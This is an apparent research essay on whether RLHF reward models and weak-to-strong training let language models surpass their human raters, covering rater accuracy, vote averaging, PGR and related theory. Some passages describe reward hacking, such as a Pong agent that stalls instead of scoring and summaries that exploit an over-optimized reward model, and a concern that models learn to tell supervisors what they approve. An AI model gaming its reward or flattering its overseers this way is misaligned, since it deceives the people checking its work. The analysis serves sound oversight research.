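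The test does show that people and models do badly on different kinds of questions. On the full set of 315 candidate questions, people did best on images and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models' results on the final questions were in the opposite order. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Raters can catch a mistake like that even if they are less accurate than the models overall, so their labels can still be useful.

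### Which tasks the first premise covers

These comparisons support the first premise for some ordinary rating work. The evidence is strongest for code review, where OpenAI's contractors missed bugs that its models found, and for technical questions outside a rater's field. The code results date from 2024 and the GPQA results from 2023, so the gap has probably widened since then for raters with the same qualifications.

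In 2025, doctors and models seemed about equally good at judging medical answers, and models have improved since. Experts still seem to judge research proposals and highly context-dependent professional work better than models do, although they may need time and discussion to do so. People are relatively strong at simple visual tasks, but they have not been shown to outperform the best models. The premise does not cover tone and taste.

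Nobody outside the companies can work out how much of the training data falls into each group. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic described how they recruited their raters and how often those raters agreed. They don't appear to have published comparable details for their current models, such as which tasks go to specialists or how long a comparison takes. The most useful figure would be how often raters choose correctly on items with known answers, broken down by subject. Companies could collect it cheaply by mixing such items into the raters' normal work.

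## Surpassing raters by averaging their errors or by judging instead of producing

A model can outperform each of its raters without knowing anything they don't. Training can pool many people's judgments so that their individual mistakes cancel out. It can also turn a person's ability to recognize good work into a model's ability to produce it. So the second premise of the argument about RLHF, that the model does better than its raters could, can be true even if the third premise, that it does so by generalizing past their labels, is false.

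### Five raters are better than one

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers, each has a 70% chance of picking the better one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes. The majority is right 83.7% of the time, although nobody in the group does better than 70%. With 25 such raters, it would be right about 98% of the time.

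The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785, in what is now called his jury theorem. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger group is more reliable, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two conditions are in tension, and that the claim of infallibility for huge groups rests on unjustified premises.

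Suppose we change the example so that one item in five misleads every rater, perhaps because the flawed answer reads more smoothly, and the raters are right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater still scores 70% (0.8 × 0.875). A majority of five is now right on 98.4% of the ordinary items and none of the misleading ones, or 78.7% overall. Adding more raters can't raise this above 80%. The raters are competent over the whole set, but they aren't independent, because they all get the misleading items wrong. Taking each item separately would make them independent, but they still wouldn't be competent on the misleading ones.

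Voting can even lower accuracy. In the earlier proofs example, raters chose the sound proof in only 20 of the 120 subtle pairs. If five people each independently had that one-in-six chance of being right, the majority would be right less than 4% of the time.

### How a reward model averages single ratings

Developers often don't pay several people to rate the same pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI application of RLHF to language models, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. The reward model still averages over the ratings, because it has to fit many similar comparisons with the same parameters.

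Suppose the data include 1,000 pairs of programs that differ mainly in whether they check for an empty list. A different person rates each pair, and 700 of them choose the program with the check. If nothing about a pair indicates whether its rater made a mistake, the reward model's best prediction for every pair is a 70% chance that the rater chose the program with the check. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that program's score must then be higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model therefore ranks it higher in all 1,000 pairs, including the 300 in which the rater chose the other program.

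Reinforcement learning can then amplify the majority's preference. If the language model was equally likely to write either program at first, the best trade-off between the score and the KL penalty gives the careful program odds of (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model would write it 70% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. If 70% of raters preferred the careless program, training would amplify that preference in the same way.

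Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in chess without a reward model. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games between human players rated up to a cutoff. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most probable move. In their mathematical setting, a model that exactly reproduces the players' mixture of moves can't beat the best player, but one that always picks the most common move sometimes can. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which the researchers link to less diversity in its data.

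Averaging doesn't require pretraining either. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small, simple network on images of handwritten digits, giving each image a single label and making half the labels wrong at random. The network misread 2.29% of new images, compared with 1.01% when all the labels were correct. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, its error rate was 8.23%. The wrong labels were spread over nine digits, so even then each wrong digit appeared only about 9% of the time, while the right one appeared 20% of the time. A comparison between two answers has only one wrong option, so averaging stops helping once raters are wrong half the time.

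Giving more weight to more accurate raters improves the average. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates and the right answers together, without an answer key. Their method starts from a majority vote, measures how often each rater departs from it, reweights the votes and repeats. It fails with one label per item, because that label is also the majority vote and every rater looks perfect. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) solve this problem by using the trained model's own predictions as provisional answers. They also find that, on a fixed budget, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times, if the workers are good enough.

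But Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a person is equally likely to make a given mistake on every item with the same right answer, so it can't account for a subtle bug that nearly everyone misses.

In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had always been right and the raters' mistakes had been independent, agreement would have reached 81%. Mistakes the raters shared could explain the shortfall, but so could inconsistency among the researchers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

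On another set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with a single rater 77.7% of the time, with a panel of at least three raters 84.4% of the time, and with the larger reward model 78.0% of the time. The reward model looked about as good as one rater and worse than a panel, although standard errors of up to four points make the gap with the panel uncertain. One reason for that gap may be that the reward model added a bias of its own. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

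### Judging work the rater couldn't do

Christiano and colleagues' best-known experiment involved the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Demonstrating a backflip with it would be very hard for a person, who would have to choose the force at each joint from moment to moment. It is also unclear how to write a scoring rule for a good backflip. But a person can easily tell which of two short clips looks more like a backflip.

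The researchers did the rating themselves. They made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, first between clips of an untrained robot and then between new clips as it practiced. By the end, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

Those 900 choices contain at most a few hundred bytes of information, far too little to specify the robot's movements. The raters supplied the goal, and the robot found the movements through practice in the simulator. It had no pretraining, so this is an unusually clear example of a system surpassing its raters at a task through their judgments alone.

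*Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a harder version, in which the Hopper learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. The reward model needed to take earlier movements into account, because no single moment shows how many times the robot has turned. The robot failed to learn the trick with a reward model that scored each moment separately. A rater's ability to recognize good work is useful only if the reward model can represent what the rater saw.

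In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiment, raters compared two summaries, each under 48 tokens long, of a Reddit post. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, so the raters needed no special knowledge. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed had they known the story. After reading it, they recorded which summary was better and how confident they were. The full dataset has 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours to collect.

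In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred a summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the one written by the post's own author. A model about five times larger, also trained with human feedback, won about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. A model ten times the size of the first, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, won just 43% of the time.

This shows that training on human judgments can make a model better than the human examples it started from. It doesn't show that the model wrote better than its raters, because the competing summaries came from Reddit users. The results were also judged by raters hired and trained in the same way as those who provided the training judgments, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes that they all shared.

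### How search turns judging into producing

Suppose a model writes a good summary 10% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of good summaries and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are good, and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 900 bad ones. Half the accepted drafts are therefore good, five times the original rate, even though the judge makes mistakes and can't write summaries itself.

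Stiennon and colleagues tested a version of this called best-of-N, in which the model writes N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the language model, but the model has to write N drafts every time. Reinforcement learning does the extra work in advance, training the model until it tends to write a high-scoring summary on its first attempt.

Training through a reward model adds no human information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons it learned from, and that generating more answers can't restore it. They prove that, under idealized conditions, training a language model directly on the comparisons should work as well as going through a reward model. In practice, going through a reward model usually works better. They find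 most support for the explanation that, on many tasks, judging is simpler than producing. The comparisons are then enough to learn a fairly simple judge, and reinforcement learning needs to consider only the ways of writing that such a judge would rate highly. Sun and colleagues also rely on judging being simpler than producing when they train reward models on easy mathematics.

Searching for outputs that the judge scores highly also turns up outputs that it scores highly by mistake. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized harder against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the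 ball in play indefinitely. Fresh comparisons on the model's latest behavior can correct such failures, but only if raters can still see what is wrong.

### When judging stops being easier

A backflip is easy to judge because a failed one looks wrong. A summary is harder to judge, but the rater can read the whole post. In many tasks, raters don't have this advantage. In the video game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues' method never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because the short clips shown to raters were confusing and hard to evaluate.

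Subtle bugs are a more important example. A program can look right on every line and still fail on one unusual input. To find the bug, a reviewer may have to work out how the program behaves on inputs its author never considered, which can take longer than writing the program. This may be part of why OpenAI's code reviewers missed inserted bugs that models caught.

Long arguments can similarly be very hard to check, even when each step is easy to follow. If the flaw is a contradiction between two steps, a reader has 45 pairs of steps to compare in a 10-step argument and 1,225 in a 50-step argument.

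If raters can't see a flaw, they choose flawed and sound answers equally often, other things being equal. In the example with 1,000 drafts, a judge that accepts 60% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones leaves the share of good drafts at 10%, no matter how many drafts it judges.

Judging may also get harder as a model improves, because the obvious mistakes disappear first. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 71% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries from a model trained only by imitation. They agreed about 60% of the time, with a standard error of six points, on pairs from a model of the same size trained with human feedback. The reward model's agreement with individual raters also fell, from about 70% to 62%, and this result is firmer because the standard errors were two points or less. The raters may have judged less well, or the summaries may have been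 equally good, but in either case further comparisons provide less guidance.

### Whether this is weak-to-strong generalization

On the broadest definition, averaging qualifies as weak-to-strong training, because it doesn't matter how the student comes to outperform its supervisor. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on labels that were 50% correct scored 97.7%, and the same network scored 99.0% with correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (97.7 − 50) / (99.0 − 50), or 0.97. PGR is calculated only from accuracy, so it can be high even for a tiny network with no pretraining, which few people would say knew more than its supervisor.

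In a looser sense, a student trained on raters' judgments arguably does surpass them. Raters who could never make the Hopper do a backflip trained a system that can, so the system is far better than they are at the task itself. A company that wants good summaries may not care whether the improvement came from search or from generalization.

The case against averaging is that the labels already contained the right answer, spread over many people. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with invented facts. A model trained on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the experts made different mistakes. The paper calls this skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill generalization, in which the model combines knowledge from several experts to answer questions that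 no single expert could. It also notes that non-experts often share misconceptions, so denoising can't be relied on.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reward models on unreliable labels in biology, also separates the two. It describes Dawid and Skene's approach as combining conflicting labels, and weak-to-strong generalization as a strong student using its better internal representations to outperform its supervisors.

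The case against counting judging as weak-to-strong generalization is simpler. Raters who are worse than the model only at producing outputs can still give sound labels, so the model has nothing to generalize past. Burns and colleagues list the idea that evaluation is easier than generation among the things that scalable oversight exploits, and they contrast scalable oversight with their own aim of generalizing beyond human supervision.

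The narrower answer is more useful for RLHF. In the earlier example with shared mistakes, a reward model that averaged its raters' judgments perfectly would score 80%, compared with 70% for an individual rater. If the ceiling were 100%, its PGR would be one-third, even though it would get every misleading item wrong. A better test is whether the reward model judges more accurately than a large panel of its own raters. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model showed no sign of doing so.

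The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a reward model can average only over comparisons that it treats as similar. To learn from the 1,000 pairs of programs, it has to recognize the missing check in each pair, whatever the surrounding code. Suppose raters notice a missing check in a ten-line program but usually overlook it in a thousand-line one. A reward model that represents both as the same flaw might penalize the flaw in both, even though most of the labels on long programs were wrong. That would go beyond averaging, and it would depend on what the model had learned before it was trained on any ratings.

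## Drawing out what the model already knows from weak labels

A wrong answer can still show what kind of answer someone wants. Somerstep and colleagues told Falcon-7B, a small open language model, to answer like a pirate and asked it who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon answered in a pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. They then showed GPT-3.5, a stronger model, some of Falcon's other pirate answers and asked it the same question. GPT-3.5 copied the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman.

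Falcon's answers were enough to convey the task, but they can't have taught GPT-3.5 who was in the film, which it learned in pretraining. Raters' choices may work the same way in RLHF, by showing a model that raters want sound code, which it can already recognize.

The labels also contain the raters' mistakes, and training rewards the model for predicting those too. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, compares the student's situation to Bayesian reasoning. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the true one, but the student may start with a strong prior for the true one.

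Suppose raters label 20 claims as true or false and get two wrong. One rule the student could learn is "say whether the claim is true", with a 10% chance that any label is wrong. Under this rule, the probability of those 20 labels is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. Another rule is "say what these raters would say". If it predicts every label, the probability is 1, so the labels favor copying the raters by about 670 to 1. The student will still learn the first rule if pretraining made it more than 670 times as likely as copying before the student saw the labels. With 200 labels and 20 mistakes, the odds in favor of copying rise to about 10²⁸ to 1.

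Real training isn't exact Bayesian updating, and no rule predicts people perfectly. But the calculation shows why a student might get worse with more labels, and why it matters how easily the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### GPT-4 with a much weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues measured how often this works. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The weakest supervisors were roughly at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often wrote incoherent paragraphs.

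The team took 22 public datasets that test language models on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. Each dataset had equal numbers of both answers, so guessing would score 50%. The supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labeled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes", which carry more information than a rater's choice between two answers.

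Plain training on these labels nearly always produced a student better than its supervisor. Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is more encouraging because it suggests that a more capable model makes better use of the same flawed labels.

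These figures are now three years old, and GPT-4 is no longer a strong model, but the basic effect has held up in open models. EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion) on 25 datasets, including the original 22. On four of them, every model was almost perfect, which left nothing to measure. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

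All of these tasks have an answer key, and many resemble exercises on the web. The effect was much weaker on the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

### Letting the student overrule its labels

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the student less likely to copy mistakes. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

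L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the probability the student gives to "yes", and w is the probability the supervisor gave. CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability matches the target, so the first term is ordinary training on the weak labels. In the second term, h is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets the weight of this term. The rounding threshold moves so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes", which stops the student from becoming confident that the answer is always "yes".

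Suppose the student gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and the supervisor gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student from 0.9 toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the two terms combine into a single target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The distance to the target falls from 0.6 to 0.075 and the pull weakens in proportion, so the student barely moves. If the claim is false, the term weighted by α makes the student's mistake harder to correct.

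The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have the most influence early on, when the student is still learning what the task is.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, the student's score would rise from 67.5% to almost 84%. The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and it worsened results on some datasets.

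EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence term helps. It beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance. This is consistent with the original result, because EleutherAI's two models were closer in size, and Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit when the size gap was that small.

The 25% figure is more relevant to ordinary RLHF than the 80% figure, because standard reward-model training has no confidence term. The 80% figure is better evidence of the abilities the model already had. The confidence term gave the student no additional correct information, so the extra accuracy must have come from abilities that plain training on the weak labels had failed to bring out.

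### Chess and smaller steps

In the chess experiments, a model read the moves of a game as text and had to give the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then labeled another 50,000 with its own moves, and the student trained on those labels.

The chess results were less consistent than those on language tasks. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger. This is partly because a larger student has a higher ceiling, so it has to improve just to keep the same PGR, and the chess students mostly didn't improve enough. For example, if the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the student solves 30%, PGR is 0.5 when the ceiling is 40% but only 0.2 when the ceiling is 70%.

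If rating is more like chess than the language tasks, raters will be able to bring out a smaller share of a model's ability as models improve.

Small gaps in size worked better than large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried dividing a large gap into steps, a method they call bootstrapping. The weakest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. They used two intermediate models.

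Suppose four models of increasing size would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of puzzles after training on correct solutions. If the smallest supervises the largest directly with a PGR of 0.1, the largest reaches 26%. If each model instead supervises the next largest, which is called bootstrapping, and every step has a PGR of 0.4, the second model reaches 28%, the third about 41% and the largest about 56%. In actual experiments, bootstrapping helped in chess, especially for the largest students, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with reward models.

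Training models in a chain, with each one supervising the next, can pass errors along. Somerstep and colleagues tried this on their pirate task, with Llama 2 7B supervising GPT-3.5, which then supervised GPT-4o mini. On a test of common misconceptions, the final model's answers scored 3.8 out of 10 for content. The score was 7.3 when the researchers instead had the strong model rewrite the weak answers before training on them.

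### How much the labels contributed

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it can't show how well the student would have done without weak labels. Burns and colleagues partly answered that question by testing prompts on seven of the language tasks. Smaller models did poorly when simply asked the questions. But with five correctly answered examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after training on a full set of correct labels.

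Five yes-or-no answers contain at most five bits of information. They can't teach a model science or ethics, so the model must already have been able to do most of the task. Five examples with weak labels worked worse than five with correct labels, so the errors still mattered. But for the largest students, the five weakly labeled examples worked as well as plain training on the weak labels, and sometimes better.

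The models had seen many chess games during pretraining and could solve some puzzles without further training. After training on labels from much weaker supervisors, some of them solved fewer puzzles than before.

Somerstep and colleagues therefore argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms a copy of itself that had no weak supervision. In their experiments with math word problems, GPT-3.5 often did substantially worse after training on weaker models' solutions, which is a failure by their standard regardless of the PGR.

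Their baseline is right for judging whether training added anything, but it is a harsh test of RLHF when the strong model has already been trained as an assistant. GPT-3.5 was already answering the public's questions before the experiment, so weak labels had little left to draw out. A base model that replies to a question with unrelated web text has much more to gain from them.

Besides selecting a task, training on weak labels can make correct answers easier to read from a model's internal activations. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations and leaves the model unchanged. A probe trained on correct labels got 72% of answers right when it read the original large model, and 78% when it read a copy that had been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The copy's own answers were noticeably less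 accurate than the probe's, so judging the copy by those answers alone would underestimate the improvement.

### Doing without the labels

If labels mostly identify the task, a model might not need them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method that has a pretrained model label its own training data. The method starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and removes contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being labeled correct. It usually keeps a change only if the whole set of labels becomes easier for the model to predict. The researchers then train the model on the finished set.

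On mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on correct labels. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' choices. The second result is harder to interpret because the researchers graded the model against the majority vote of four people, while the crowdworkers' training data had one vote per comparison. The model may have been approximating a panel's vote, which is a form of averaging.

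Another experiment gives clearer evidence, with real people as the weak supervisors. The model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people got 60% of the test pairs right, but only 54% of the pairs that the researchers used as training examples. Trained on labels it generated itself, the model reached 80%, the same as with correct labels. When the researchers instead put the human labels, which were barely better than chance, in a prompt, the model did much worse than it was capable of.

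Wen and colleagues then trained a realistic assistant. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons, giving it only the description that one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

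This suggests that, for much of what an assistant does, thousands of human choices added little to what the model could infer from one sentence. But the human labels did help with code and mathematics, where raters seem most likely to make mistakes. Anthropic may have used specialists for those labels, or even flawed labels may have contained something the model lacked. The scores came from another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, so they don't show which assistant's programs worked.

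Labels remain necessary when the model cannot infer what people want. Wen and colleagues invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because what a model has learned about good poems has nothing to do with the sun. A company's rules about tone, or about which requests to refuse, may be closer to this example than to mathematics. The model has to learn such rules from the raters' choices.

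### What pretraining has to supply

Guan and colleagues' digit-reading network became more accurate than its labels without pretraining, by averaging out random mistakes. Drawing out existing knowledge, by contrast, should require pretraining, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that it does. They repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on hundreds of copies saved throughout the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models.

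The early copies did not outperform their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was abrupt enough that Yao and colleagues call it a phase transition. Success also correlated with how far a model represented concepts as simple directions in its internal activations, which fits the earlier results from linear probes.

They also prove, for a simplified model, that a student starting from random parameters does worse than its supervisor even if it trains on correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the right answer can improve on its supervisor until the supervisor's bias stops it. The proof has limited generality because they chose a kind of problem that a network can't learn from scratch with the amount of data allowed. The experiments are better evidence that language models need pretraining to improve on their supervisors.

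### When a student can't copy the mistakes

Several theories try to explain when a student will do better than its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

Each quantity is an average squared difference. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the supervisor by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.15.

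The student's disagreement with its supervisor guarantees improvement for a geometric reason. We can picture every function the student could learn as a point on a flat sheet of paper, and assume the correct function is on the sheet. The supervisor's function is a point above the sheet, because the student can't reproduce it exactly. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the sheet, directly below the supervisor. The supervisor, the student and the correct function form a right triangle, so Pythagoras's theorem gives 0.20 = 0.15 + 0.05. The disagreement is the part of the supervisor's error that the student could not copy.

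This requires the student to be able to learn the correct function. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, giving the student the poorer representation of the data, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had *lost*. The theorem also assumes that training minimizes squared error and finds the best possible fit. The functions the student can learn must also form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. That is true if training changes only the last layer of a network.

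A reward model meets few of these conditions. Its loss is logarithmic, developers normally train more than the last layer, and nobody knows whether it can represent what people ought to prefer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the cross-entropy loss used in classification, which is much closer to the Bradley–Terry loss. But without convexity, the extended result applies to a combination of several strong models and has an extra error term that disappears only as the number of models grows.

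A supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine what the student learns, which is the more useful lesson for RLHF. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers are possible if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels and the supervisors' error has two parts, one of size 4 and one of size 1. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its supervisors' error, if it can represent only the larger part.

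The analysis covers only linear learners and squared error, but it gives another reason why equally accurate groups of raters, like the two in the earlier proofs example, could produce different reward models. A reward model can easily represent a shared preference for long answers, but it can't predict a tired rater's wrong click from the text.

### Neighbors, pirates and hidden features

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the same effect by how the student handles similar examples. They assume that most mislabeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. A student that copied one mistake would then also get many correctly labeled neighbors wrong, which would increase its training loss.

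One test of this theory used a deliberately crude rule to label film reviews. The rule called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. A student that only counted words could copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. The student in the test was a simple classifier applied to the output of a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. Mislabeled negative reviews had more of the kind of neighbors the theory relies on, and the theory correctly predicted an improvement only for negative reviews.

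RLHF may meet these conditions for some errors but not others. In the proofs example, a reward model could correct the raters' choices on subtle pairs if it treated those pairs as neighbors of the easy ones, but not if it grouped proofs by how smoothly they read. A developer needs correct labels to check which of these happens, so the theory provides no assurance about tasks that nobody can grade.

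The more pessimistic result from Somerstep and colleagues, that a student trained directly on biased labels can't eliminate the error, mostly doesn't contradict these theories. In their model, both the supervisor's mistake and the right answer are linear functions of the same inputs, so the student can copy the mistake in full. In Charikar and colleagues' formula, the disagreement would then be zero, and so would the guaranteed gain.

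Somerstep and colleagues instead have the strong model write new labels. Their method assumes that a language model is a mixture of possible ways to respond, including the desired one. A few weak examples then make the model more likely to respond in the desired way, even if the examples contain errors. This assumption is reasonable for a pirate voice, which is easy to recognize and separate from the facts. It's less clear that "judge code correctly" and "judge code the way a hurried reviewer does" are as easy to tell apart. Ordinary RLHF also trains on raters' choices without having the model rewrite them first.

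*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) is the theory closest in subject to RLHF, because it deals with reward models. Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed a task's key feature down to a region of the model's internal representations, but hasn't identified the feature itself. The weak supervisor's scores then identify it. The amount of data needed depends on the size of that region (in one simulation, 128 dimensions instead of 1,024). The student also keeps its other abilities, which ordinary training on the task can overwrite.

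Awano and Suzuki assume that the strong model produces the examples the supervisor scores. This fits RLHF fairly well, because a language model writes the answers that raters compare. But they use two-layer networks with idealized inputs and require the supervisor to have almost exactly the right feature already. Their strong model surpasses the supervisor mainly by retaining abilities the supervisor never had. It doesn't learn to correct a serious bias on the task itself, as a model trained with RLHF would need to do if raters kept missing the same bugs.

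All of these theories cover only the training before reinforcement learning. They describe a student's average error on examples like the ones it trained on, not its error on the unusual answers that reinforcement learning finds.

### Human knowledge and human mistakes

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic about superhuman models, partly because pretraining data already contains examples of people doing the tasks well. Questions much like those in their science dataset, for example, almost certainly appear on the web with answers. A future model might have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these could be harder to draw out.

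One experiment tested whether the effect depends on such text. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a much better vision model that had been trained on unlabeled images. The student still did considerably better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can apply a skill it has never seen demonstrated, though classifying photographs is far from superhuman work.

This concern matters less for ordinary RLHF. Raters mostly judge work that some human expert could do, and the expert's writing is probably in the pretraining data. Burns and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their experiment, but it is realistic for ordinary RLHF.

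They also warn that future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, could simply learn to give the answers a human supervisor would approve. In contrast, a large model supervised by GPT-2 has little reason to have learned how GPT-2 goes wrong, so it may find the truth easier to learn than its supervisor's mistakes.

The problem that Burns and colleagues describe for later systems already applies to RLHF. The raters are people, and the model has trained on a great deal of human writing, which contains the same misconceptions and weakness for confident prose that raters have. In the example with 20 claims, "say what these raters would say" could start out nearly as likely as "say whether the claim is true", and even a few labels would then be enough to favor copying the raters. Experiments in which one model supervises another may therefore overstate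 how often a reward model avoids copying its raters' mistakes, even when the gap in ability is the same.

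## Reward models trained on weak preference labels

In RLHF, raters' comparisons train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. The experiments closest to production therefore train a reward model on weak labels and check which answers it prefers. On the data most like production data, reward models beat their weak supervisors by much less than students did on the yes-or-no language tasks. These results are also harder to interpret because most of the experiments treat people's choices as the correct answers.

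### The test on ChatGPT's comparisons

Burns and colleagues used comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. As in the language tasks, a small model trained on half of the data and then labeled the other half for a larger model. Both were standard reward models, so the main departure from ordinary practice was using a small model instead of people to supply the labels.

The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) was usually only about 10%. It almost never exceeded 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 75%, a PGR of 10% would put the large model at 61.5%.

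One reason for the poor results is that students gradually learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before the student had finished its first pass through the data. Because it had seen each comparison at most once, it was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels. Stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about five points, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer with weak supervision wouldn't have.

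The confidence term that had worked well on the language tasks didn't help here, but extra training on text did. Before showing the student any labels, the team trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the replies, including those that raters had ranked worst. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Burns and colleagues suggest that such training makes the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. They cite a network that learned to represent whether online reviews were positive or negative just by predicting their text.

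The text didn't reveal which replies raters preferred. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have learned from them what a good reply looks like. PGR reached 30% to 40% when this extra training was combined with stopping at the best moment.

The most relevant figure for ordinary RLHF is probably between the lowest and highest of these. Developers can't stop training at the best moment, but their usual training on sample answers resembles the extra step. If it helps as much, a PGR of 20% to 30% is a better guess than 10%.

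### Why plain RLHF might scale poorly

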